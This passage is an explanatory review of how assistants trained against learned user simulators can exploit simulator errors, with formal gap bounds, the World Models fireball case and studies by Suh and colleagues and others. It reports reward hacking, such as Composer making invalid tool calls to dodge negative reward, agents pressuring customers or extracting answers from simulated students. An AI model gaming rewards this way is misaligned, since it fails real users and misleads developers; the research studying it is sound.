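# Preventing dialogue policies from exploiting errors in learned user simulators

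## What is a learned user simulator, and why train an assistant on one?

A user simulator is a program that produces the human side of a conversation with a dialogue system. Developers have used simulators since the late 1990s, at first for telephone systems that found restaurants or booked tickets, and now for assistants built on large language models. In training, the assistant converses with the simulator many thousands of times, and a learning algorithm makes the replies that led to good scores more likely. A learned simulator gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data rather than from handwritten rules. No such model matches real people in every situation, so an assistant can score well because of the model's errors. Most proposed remedies come from research on simulated robots, where the same problem is well known.

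### Conversation as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to apply it to dialogue, which is to model the dialogue as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ (at most 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

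*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses $u_t$ for the user's $t$-th message and $a_t$ for the assistant's reply. The assistant is the policy, its observation is the conversation so far, $o_t = \{u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_t\}$, and its action is the reply $a_t$. The user reads the reply and writes $u_{t+1}$, so the user is the transition function, as physics is for a robot arm. The user also has an intent $z$, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The simulator receives $z$ as an instruction, while the assistant has to infer it from the messages.

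A rollout is one simulated conversation, and the horizon is its length in turns. Suh and colleagues limit each rollout to five user messages and their replies, which is long enough for 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average score a policy $\pi$ would earn with real users, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the average it earns with the simulator under the same scoring. Training raises $\hat{J}$, but the developer wants a high $J$. The difference between them is the sim-to-real gap. Because the gap depends on $\pi$, it can widen during training even if the simulator doesn't change.

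### The simulated user and the score

A real user writes the next message and also judges the help they received. A training set-up has to replace both roles, but it can use separate programs for them. The simulated user can judge the help itself, for instance by rating the conversation. Suh and colleagues instead use two other language models as judges. Each reads the finished conversation and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The judges also receive the intent $z$, so that they can assess whether the assistant met the user's aim.

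Where the task allows it, the score can come from a checkable outcome. In Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, a conversation about cinema tickets succeeds if the assistant answers all the user's questions and books tickets that fit the user's constraints within a turn limit. A current equivalent is to compare the final state of a booking database with the correct state. For a coding assistant, the reward can be whether the final program is correct, as Lin and Tomlin (2025) point out in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*. Even checkable outcomes depend on someone's choice of what counts as success. For example, Li and colleagues count a conversation as a failure when the assistant correctly reports that no ticket fits.

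The split matters because either half can be wrong while the other is fine. A database can show the right booking even though the simulated customer volunteered details that a real one would have withheld. The scoring can also be wrong when the users are real. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Composer, the model behind the coding tool Cursor, on the reactions of real users. The training pipeline discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. The developers fixed this by changing the scoring.

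Information can also leak between the parts, so *CARE* (2026), a framework for customer-service agents, limits what each part can access. The simulated user gets its goal and the messages and pages a real customer would see. A separate program holds the true state of the order, and only the assessment holds the expected answer. Otherwise, the simulated user might mention a result that the agent had not yet produced, and the agent would pass by repeating it.

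### Rules, prompts and real users' messages

The best-known rule-based design is the agenda-based simulator. At the start of each conversation, it draws a goal. In Li and colleagues' version, the goals come from 280 labelled conversations, and each consists of constraints (the film, the date, the number of people) and requests (things the user wants to find out). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, and every turn adds or removes items. Suppose the goal is two tickets for Friday. When the assistant asks for the day, the simulator takes the date off the stack and uses a template to reply "Friday, please." When the assistant declares the task complete, the simulator checks that the stack is empty and compares the booking with the goal. The simulator never contradicts itself, but if the assistant asks whether Saturday would also work, it can't answer sensibly unless someone has written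 a rule for that question.

To make a prompted simulator, the developer instructs a general language model to play the customer. This requires no such rules and no messages from real users. *CoVe* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, uses a typical prompt for a shop's after-sales service: the model should start with a vague need, reveal the details gradually, write colloquially, and close with thanks once the agent has met every requirement. For example, a simulated customer whose kettle arrived in the wrong colour might open with "Hi, I need some help with a recent order." When the assistant asks what the problem is, the customer might reply, "The kettle in order 4417 arrived in blue, but I ordered red. I'd like to exchange it, please."

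Few real customers are so orderly. The model behind the simulator was itself trained as a helpful assistant, and this affects how it plays a user. Lin and Tomlin, for example, describe a simulated patient that tells the doctor every relevant symptom. This makes the task easier. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) reports that on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4–84.4% of the time with leading language models playing them.

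A fine-tuned simulator starts from the same sort of language model and is trained further on real users' messages. Suh and colleagues filtered WildChat to English conversations, removing duplicates and conversations with much-copied opening messages, which left 268,636 for training. They put a short summary of the user's intent before each conversation and trained the model to predict only the user's words and a special marker for where the user left. The kettle customer, played by a model fine-tuned on a shop's own chat logs, might begin with "kettle is wrong colour". If asked for the order number, the customer might reply "dont have it cant you look it up", then leave at the next question. Fine-tuned simulators have faults too. They tend to repeat their previous message, so Suh and colleagues had to detect repeats and sample again.

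Prompted and fine-tuned simulators are both learned, because a trained model produces the reply rather than a set of rules. They differ in whether real users' messages shaped that reply in particular. Some simulators combine methods. Li and colleagues use rules to choose what the user will say and a neural network for some of the wording. One of the prompted simulators that Suh and colleagues tested starts with a real person's first message and generates the user's later messages.

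### Why not train with people?

Developers train assistants on simulated users mostly because reinforcement learning needs so many conversations. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) note that a developer would have to recruit new users for every policy, which makes it prohibitively expensive to try different training settings. Simulated conversations are also faster than conversations with people. Kwan and colleagues point out that a poor starting policy puts real users off, so the successes it needs to learn from stay rare. Suh and colleagues add that putting an undertrained model in front of people is a safety risk.

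Recorded conversations are cheaper, and a developer can reuse them indefinitely. Kreyssig and colleagues object to learning from them directly because a recording covers only the situations that came up during collection, and the best strategy is probably not among those the recorded system used. They instead turned the recording into a simulator, which can respond to assistant replies that don't appear in the recording. They also explain that imitating recorded users is the right way to train the simulator, because it should behave as users typically do, but that imitation can't make the assistant better than the recorded system, as it should be.

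Cursor trains its Composer model on interactions with real users. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions in each training cycle, and can release an improved model about every five hours. They use real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer, and a simulated user "unavoidably introduces modeling error". This method requires many users, so a developer whose assistant has none yet cannot use it.

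### From 1997 to the present

Kwan and colleagues credit Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's 1997 work with first treating the choice of a dialogue system's next move as a Markov decision process. That year the three also published what Kreyssig and colleagues call the first statistical user simulator. It was a table of the probabilities $P(a_u \mid a_m)$ of each user act $a_u$ given the system's last act $a_m$. Because the table included no user goal and no memory beyond one turn, the simulated user could ask for Spanish food and a moment later for Italian. Scheffler and Young tried to fix this inconsistency with hand-built graphs around 2000, and Pietquin and Dutoit (2006) conditioned the probabilities on an explicit goal and memory. Schatzmann and colleagues published their agenda-based simulator in 2007, and it became the most prominent tool for training policies. Researchers still build on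 it, as in the agenda-driven framework *ARGUS* (2026).

Neural networks then made it practical to learn the user's side of a conversation from recordings. Kreyssig and colleagues trained a simulator on conversations between real people and a restaurant-finding system. It wrote its own sentences and could change its goal midway, for instance when told that the south of the city had no Eritrean restaurant. They judged the simulator by the policies trained on it, whereas many earlier studies had measured how closely a simulator's output resembled the recordings.

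Large language models made simulators easy to set up, since a paragraph of instructions can now replace a rulebook. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists SWEET-RL and UserRL among the recent systems that train agents with users simulated this way. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains customer-service agents with simulated customers who have a persona and a demand that the agent cannot see. Those conversations may end in acceptance, deadlock, or a frustrated customer leaving.

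Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, put more work into the simulator. They train it on human conversations and on people's own reports of why they sent each message, then use reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their requirements or refusing to clarify. They then freeze the simulator and train the agent against it, using a task reward separate from the reward used to train the simulator.

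### Learning inside a model of the data

Training an assistant against a fine-tuned user simulator is a case of offline model-based reinforcement learning. Model-based reinforcement learning learns a dynamics model, which predicts what happens after each action, and trains the policy inside it. The offline version learns this model from a fixed dataset and collects no more data while the policy trains. Here the dataset is WildChat. Each user message in it shows how a person reacted to a particular history and reply, and the fine-tuned simulator estimates $P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$ from those examples. The simulator is then frozen, and the assistant trains against it.

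Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on messages that people wrote to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. A new assistant writes different replies, and the difference grows as its training continues, so the simulator has to predict reactions to conversations unlike those it learned from. This is an instance of distribution shift.

A prompted simulator fits less closely, because it isn't estimated from records of users reacting to an assistant. It still stands in for the user's dynamics, and the policy can exploit its mistakes. Some dialogue research is model-based but not offline. For example, Deep Dyna-Q, a 2018 method that Kwan and colleagues describe, combines simulated experience with a small number of real conversations.

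### Exploiting a simulator and failing to generalise

Li and colleagues warned in 2016 that an assistant trained on a learned simulator can easily learn the simulator's "errors or loopholes", so that failed conversations count as successes and the policy looks better than it is. Simulator exploitation, in this sense, is gaining reward through behaviour that works because the simulator is wrong and that does not help real users. Lin and Tomlin give the example of a tutor that practises on a language model playing a beginner in linear algebra. The simulated beginner understands any explanation at once, so a bad explanation earns as much reward as a good one. A cruder case would be a phrase that makes the simulated user agree when a person would not. Lin and Tomlin expect reinforcement learning at sufficient scale to find such a phrase if one exists.

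An assistant can also do badly with real people because it fails to generalise, without having exploited any error in the simulator. Suppose every simulated user states its requirements fully, and the assistant learns to write excellent drafts from them. Real users who state their requirements fully would be just as pleased with the drafts. But the assistant would do badly with a user who gives half the requirements and gets annoyed at questions, because it has had no practice with such users. Suh and colleagues think that prompted simulators make this failure more likely, because their messages are so predictable that the assistant sees only a narrow part of what people do.

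To tell the two apart, one can take a conversation that earned a high reward in simulation and give the same reply at the same point to real users with the same intent. If their reactions earn much less reward, the high reward depended on the simulator's error. If they react much as the simulator did, the reply was sound, and the assistant's losses must come from situations that the simulator never produced. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because more varied simulated users give the assistant practice in situations it would otherwise miss but don't correct an error they all share. For example, a tutor can still earn rewards for bad explanations if every simulated student understands everything at once.

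## How does training turn a simulator's errors into the assistant's strategy?

While an assistant trains on a simulator, the learning algorithm has no information about how real users would have reacted. It has only the score in simulation, which is the real score plus an error:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

The error $e(\pi)$ is positive if the simulator overrates the policy and negative if the simulator underrates it. In training, the sum can rise because the assistant gets better at helping people or because it shifts to behaviour that only works on the simulator, and the reward looks the same in both cases.

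### Two strategies for a booking assistant

Suppose an assistant that books hotel rooms has two ways to deal with a hesitant customer. It can ask about a constraint ("Do you need free cancellation?") or press the customer to agree ("This is the last room at this price. Shall I book it?"). The success rates here are invented:

| Strategy | Real users | Simulation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
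| Pressing | 45% | 85% | +40 points |

At the start, the assistant asks in 90% of conversations and presses in the other 10%. Its average success is 73.3% in simulation and 67.5% with real users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common training method that generates a group of conversations for each task, 32 in this paper, and compares each conversation's reward with the group's average. Here, pressing scores 11.7 points above the average and asking 1.3 points below it, so the update makes pressing more likely. Once the assistant presses half the time, it succeeds in 78.5% of simulated conversations and 57.5% of real ones. When it always presses, the figures are 85% and 45%, but a developer who watched only the training curve would see only the steady rise in simulated success.

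Training favors pressing because the simulator overrates it by 38 points more than it overrates asking, which outweighs pressing's real disadvantage of 25 points. If the simulator had overrated both strategies by 15 points, training would have correctly settled on asking. So a simulator that is too easy can still be good for training if it overrates every strategy the assistant might try by about the same amount.

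A simulator can mislead training even if it doesn't overestimate success overall. Suppose a hundred strategies each succeed 60% of the time with real users, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The strategy with the highest simulated score will appear, on average, to succeed about 72.5% of the time, though its real rate is 60%. This overestimate grows as the search covers more strategies.

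*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, points out that the same optimization produces both discoveries and exploits. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move so odd that Go players suspected its operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo had practised under the exact rules of Go, so no error in the rules could have inflated the move's value. In a learned simulator, a surprising strategy may score highly because it is a real discovery or because the simulator is wrong.

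In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) found an error much like the one in the booking example. The data came from recorded conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, where an AI sales agent talks to parents seeking a partner for their child. At chosen points, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and had it write the parent's next message. A separate call to a language model then classified the real and simulated messages by the same scheme. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages showed the parent considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%.

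Training that rewards signs of interest would therefore teach an assistant to make sales pitches. Training that rewards only decisions to buy might not, because among parents who never paid, the share of messages showing an imminent decision to buy was 4.3% in both the recordings and the simulation.

### A limit on the gap for one policy

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sim-to-real gap of any given policy $\pi$ (their Theorem 3.2):

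$$\left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

$H$ is the horizon, with turns numbered from 0 to $H-1$. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, in absolute value, that a single turn can bring. $J$ and $\hat{J}$ are here the expected sums of the rewards over all turns, without discounting. The remaining symbol, $\delta_i$, is the simulator error at turn $i$:

$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)} \left\| T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h,a) - T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid h,a) \right\|_1$$

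In this formula, $h$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the assistant's reply. $T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid h,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next message from a real user, and $T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid h,a)$ gives the same for the simulator. The double bars with subscript 1 denote the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all possible messages. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no message in common. The average $\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)}$ is over the histories and replies that occur at turn $i$ when $\pi$ talks to real users.

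If users could only accept or refuse, there would be two probabilities to compare. With 50% of real users and 52.5% of simulated users accepting, the distance would be 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05.

The proof bounds how far simulated conversations drift from real ones. Let $D_t$ be the $\ell_1$ distance between the distributions of histories at turn $t$ with real users and with the simulator. Conversations start the same way in both, so $D_0 = 0$. In each turn, the simulator's error on real histories adds at most $\delta_t$. The existing drift does not grow, because applying the same policy and simulator to two distributions of histories cannot move them further apart. Hence $D_{t+1} \le D_t + \delta_t$, and $D_t$ is at most the sum of all earlier errors.

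The expected reward at turn $t$ depends on the history and the user's reaction, so it differs between the two settings by at most $R_{\max}(D_t + \delta_t)$. In the sum over all turns, an error at turn $i$ counts once in that turn and once in every later turn, for a total of $H-i$ times.

For five turns, a maximum reward of 1 per turn and an error of 0.05 at each turn, the limit is

$$1 \times (5+4+3+2+1) \times 0.05 = 0.75$$

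The gap is at most 15% of the largest possible return, which is 5. An error in the first turn counts five times as much as one in the last. If every turn has the same error $\delta$, the sum is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length $H$. The limit in a companion theorem about training on recorded histories grows at a similar rate.

The square appears because rewards arrive at every turn. Many training set-ups, including the one Suh and colleagues use, instead give a single score at the end. Only the last turn's term then remains, and the same proof gives a limit of $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$. For the five turns above, this limit is 0.25, on a score of at most 1.

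### Training moves the policy

The theorem holds for every policy, but each policy has its own $\delta_i$, because $\delta_i$ is an average over the histories that the policy produces. Before training, a developer can estimate the simulator's error only on conversations with an earlier assistant.

Suppose the percentages in the booking example describe the customer's immediate reaction, favourable or unfavourable. The $\ell_1$ distance between real and simulated reactions is then 0.04 after a question and 0.8 after pressing. If the assistant in the recordings pressed in one turn out of a hundred, the average error is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.05, the value that gave a limit of 0.75 in the calculation above. After training, the simulator is the same but the assistant presses at every turn, so the average error is 0.8 and the limit rises to 12. Since no return can exceed 5, the limit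 no longer guarantees anything.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the general problem. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit again and again. Developers usually fit simulators for average accuracy on recorded data. Dann and colleagues propose to judge a simulator instead by its largest gap over a whole class of policies $\Pi$,

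$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \left|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\right|$$

and to train the simulator to make this maximum small.

By this standard, some inaccuracies are harmless. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static predicts the picture badly, but every policy still earns the right reward. Missing typos may be a similar case in dialogue. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customers, reports why those played by Gemini and Doubao models were judged non-human. The reasons included a lack of typos, fillers and other human imperfections in 93.8–98.8% of cases, and too much information at once in 78.2–87.2%. An assistant can probably do without practice on typos, but a customer who tells it everything at once changes which questions it needs to ask.

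Because of distribution shift, the simulator's error tends to be largest on behaviors the assistant learns during training. When the assistant develops a habit that doesn't appear in the recordings, the simulator has no example of how a person would react to it, but it still writes a fluent reply.

Even a recent simulator may have been exposed to only one kind of assistant. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, which was trained and tested with a single assistant model, Qwen3.5-9B. The paper notes that a robust simulator should respond naturally to both excellent and poor assistants.

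### The game in which monsters stopped shooting

*World Models* (2018) is the classic demonstration. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player for a scenario based on the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They used the recordings to train one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed picture and whether the player dies. They trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, using a method that tries many variants and moves towards those that survive longest. They then put the controller into the real game.

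In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. No such movement exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually work by reaching states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

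They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. At a low temperature the model almost always produces the likeliest outcome, and at a high one it produces unlikely outcomes more often. For each temperature they compared the controller's average score in the learned game with its score over 100 runs of the real one (± gives the spread between runs):

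| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with almost perfect scores in the learned game did slightly worse in the real game than a random player. The best score in the real game came at a temperature of 1.15, where the learned game was harder than the real one. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less from it, though its results varied less between runs.

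At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters failed to shoot no matter what the player did, because the model never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms. The controller had no fireballs to practise on, so it never learned to dodge. This isn't quite exploitation. Making fireballs vanish is a better example, because it depended on particular movements that the search had to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller also received the internal state of the model that generated the game, which made the model easier to manipulate. An assistant normally receives only the simulated user's messages, so it has to find the simulator's weak points by trying different replies.

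### What an assistant could learn from a simulated user's errors

Prompted simulators often agree with wrong answers. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject the edit and ask for another, but an uncorrected simulator might accept it and compliment the assistant. If the user's approval counts towards the reward, the assistant can learn to present every edit confidently without checking it. If the reward instead comes from a program that compares the finished document with a reference text, approval alone doesn't increase it. The simulator's approval still does some harm, because the assistant receives no objections and gets no practice in repairing its mistakes.

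An assistant can sometimes exploit a simulator that leaks its hidden goal, even when the scoring is sound. In the tutoring task that Wang and colleagues use, the simulated student's instructions include the correct solution, and the assistant earns its reward if its final answer is correct. If the student gives the solution away too easily, the assistant could learn to ask "What do you think the answer is?" and repeat the reply, earning full reward without teaching anything.

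In a booking task, the equivalent is an assistant that opens with one broad question and never learns to ask for missing details. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks and found that simulators tend to put more specific information into each message. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to play users, gave an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

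*ARGUS* roughly estimates how many successes depend on faulty simulation. A language model checked each conversation against 12 criteria, such as whether the simulated customer invented facts or ignored its constraints. Among successful conversations, 48.1–60.6% contained at least one violation with the comparison simulators, compared with 33.6% with the ARGUS simulator. Many of these violations made the agent's job easier, because the customer revealed key information early or gave in when the agent struggled. But the figures overstate the number of undeserved successes, since a formatting fault alone counts as a violation.

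The assistant can also exploit predictable phrasing. If a simulated user nearly always reacts to the same words in the same way, the assistant can learn which words bring a hint or a yes. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for customer-service and similar agents, includes an experiment on this that closely resembles the one with the fireballs. Two agents based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with users played by DeepSeek-V3.2, whose temperature was 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The agent with the low-temperature users received higher rewards sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the users in tests, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score did not fall this way when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the users. The agent trained with more varied users received lower rewards in training, but it kept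 its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

*LOGIGEN* interprets this as the agent exploiting phrasing peculiar to DeepSeek-V3.2. That is plausible, but the curves don't show which phrases were responsible, and an agent trained on too narrow a range of users might produce similar curves. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have performed with people.

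Simulated users also have nearly unlimited patience. Chen points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't give up because the matter isn't worth the trouble. Unless training penalizes extra turns, an assistant could learn to ask ten questions where two would do, or to keep selling after a refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that real people used accusatory language, such as "This is ridiculous", more often than simulated users did. Simulated users more often redirected the conversation politely. When simulating users, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

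A developer might try to fix this by telling the simulator that it may lose interest. Chen tested such an instruction on the matchmaking conversations. Without it, simulated versions of the parents who never bought showed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real parents. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The instruction brought the average level of engagement close to that of the real parents. But it made the simulator generally more reluctant, so simulated versions of parents who went on to pay now appeared less interested than the real ones. An assistant trained with this version would meet more refusals but get little practice in telling which customers were about to leave.

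## Do assistants trained on simulated users fail with real people?

Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained on a fully prompted simulator improved greatly with that simulator but not measurably with people. An assistant trained on a fine-tuned simulator did improve with people. It is harder to establish why the prompted simulator helped its assistant so little. That assistant may have exploited its simulator's errors, or it may have practised on too narrow a range of users.

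### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues started every assistant from the same small model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They kept the learning algorithm, the scoring instructions and the two judge models the same, and changed only the simulator. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in different ways:

- Fully prompted: the model invents every user message from a summary of the user's intent.
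- Real opening: the first message comes from a real WildChat conversation, and the prompted model invents the rest.
- Personas: the conversation also opens with a real message, and the prompted model then plays a randomly chosen type of user, such as an impatient one or a careless typist.
- Fine-tuned: the conversation opens with a real message, and a version of the model fine-tuned on WildChat writes the rest.

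The standard prompt instructed the model simulating the user to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in as little effort as possible. None of the prompts included instructions to make users easy to help. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

For the test with people, the researchers recruited 283 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They assigned each participant one of three kinds of writing (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement), and the participant chose a topic. The participant then wrote at least five messages. After each message, replies from two unnamed assistants appeared side by side, and the participant picked the better one and explained the choice. The conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 decisions per pair.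 A tie counts as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fully prompted simulator's assistant against the untrained one | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator's assistant against the untrained one | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator's assistant against the fully prompted simulator's | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants liked the complete, tidy drafts from the assistant trained with the fully prompted simulator, but often found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. They often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but it lost when they wanted something short or in a strict format.

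### How much did the real opening message help?

Of the two simulators in the human study, only the fine-tuned one had learned from real users' messages, and only its conversations opened with a real message. The study cannot show how much each advantage mattered, but an automatic test of all four simulators gives some indication.

That test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that WildChat's public release leaves out. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three language models that had no part in the training then vote on whether the reply meets each item on that conversation's checklist, which has 11.4 items on average.

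| Training simulator | Checklist items met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Fully prompted | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Using a real opening message closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap in checklist score between the fully prompted simulator and the fine-tuned one. Real openings may therefore explain part of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage with people. Realistic follow-up messages also seem to matter, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of comparisons with the one trained with the real-opening simulator. WildBench may somewhat overstate the fine-tuned simulator's advantage, since its conversations, unlike the Prolific participants, come from the same collection as the simulator's training data.

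The advantage was largest in open-ended work. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met a share of checklist items 12.9 percentage points higher than the assistant trained with the fully prompted simulator. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The human study covered only writing, so it probably tested the area where the choice of simulator matters most.

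Making the prompted simulator more capable helped little. Assistants trained with a persona-prompted Qwen3 simulator beat the untrained assistant 60.0% of the time when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and 63.3% when it had 32 billion. With fine-tuned simulators, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real messages more closely.

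They also trained an assistant without any simulator. It wrote a single reply at each point in a recorded WildChat conversation, and the usual judges scored each reply. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's checklist items, almost as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than the assistants trained with the three prompted simulators. WildBench suits this method because the test has the same form as the training. In whole conversations with fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator scored 1.6 to 1.9 points higher out of 100. Still, a developer who already has recorded conversations may do better to train on them directly than to prompt a model to play the user.

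### Exploitation or narrow practice?

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that it had not trained on. They used the four training simulators and a fifth, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer OpenAI models. The scores below come from the two judges used in training, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, named after its training simulator:

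| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Fully prompted | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fully prompted simulator gained 20.0 points over the untrained assistant when tested with that same simulator. It also gained 12.0 and 11.9 points with the two fine-tuned simulators, so about 60% of the improvement carried over to the simulated users least like those it had trained on. This suggests that the assistant had not mostly learned tricks that work only on its training simulator, because then it should have scored about the same as the untrained assistant with the others.

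Narrow practice explains this pattern well. The assistant learned behavior that helps with many simulated users, but it rarely practiced with users who withhold information or ask ambiguous follow-up questions. The scores by conversation length also support this explanation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in longer conversations, and they fell faster for the assistant trained with the real-opening simulator than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When the real-opening simulator played the user, the difference between these two assistants stayed about the same at every length.

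This doesn't rule out exploitation. Suh and colleagues suspect that some of the high training scores reflect behaviour specific to the prompted simulators. Those simulators share a base model and most of their instructions, so a trick that works on one could work on the others. It is less clear why such a trick would add 12 points with a simulator that imitates real messages.

The judges may explain some of the gains that carried over. An assistant that learns what the two judges reward will score higher in every row of the table, whoever plays the user. On WildBench, where other models judged the replies, the fully prompted simulator's assistant led the untrained one by only 2.5 percentage points, and people preferred neither. These measures have different scales, so they don't show how much of the 12 points came from learning what the judges reward. The judges alone can't explain why the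 fine-tuned simulator's assistant did better with people, because both assistants trained with the same judges.

The human study may also have missed some skills. Participants compared single replies, and each conversation continued from the reply they preferred. If an assistant asked a useful question in its first message but the participant preferred another reply, the conversation continued without the question, so the answer couldn't improve later replies.

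The experiment also gave the assistant limited opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors. Suh and colleagues trained for about 300 steps, penalized the assistant slightly for drifting from its original behaviour, and chose a version from the point where the reward levelled off. A larger assistant, or one trained for longer, might exploit more errors. They trained each combination of assistant and simulator only once, so their intervals cover variation among participants and conversations but not between training runs. When they repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the four simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench, which makes it less likely that the order was due to chance. All the conversations were in English.

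A separate team, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Their simulators, which were fine-tuned on WildChat and also rate each of the assistant's replies, trained better assistants than prompted simulators did.

### A score that fell with a different customer

The result of the temperature experiment in *LOGIGEN* looks more like exploitation. The agent trained with users that DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated at low temperature got worse late in training at serving retail customers simulated by GPT-4.1.

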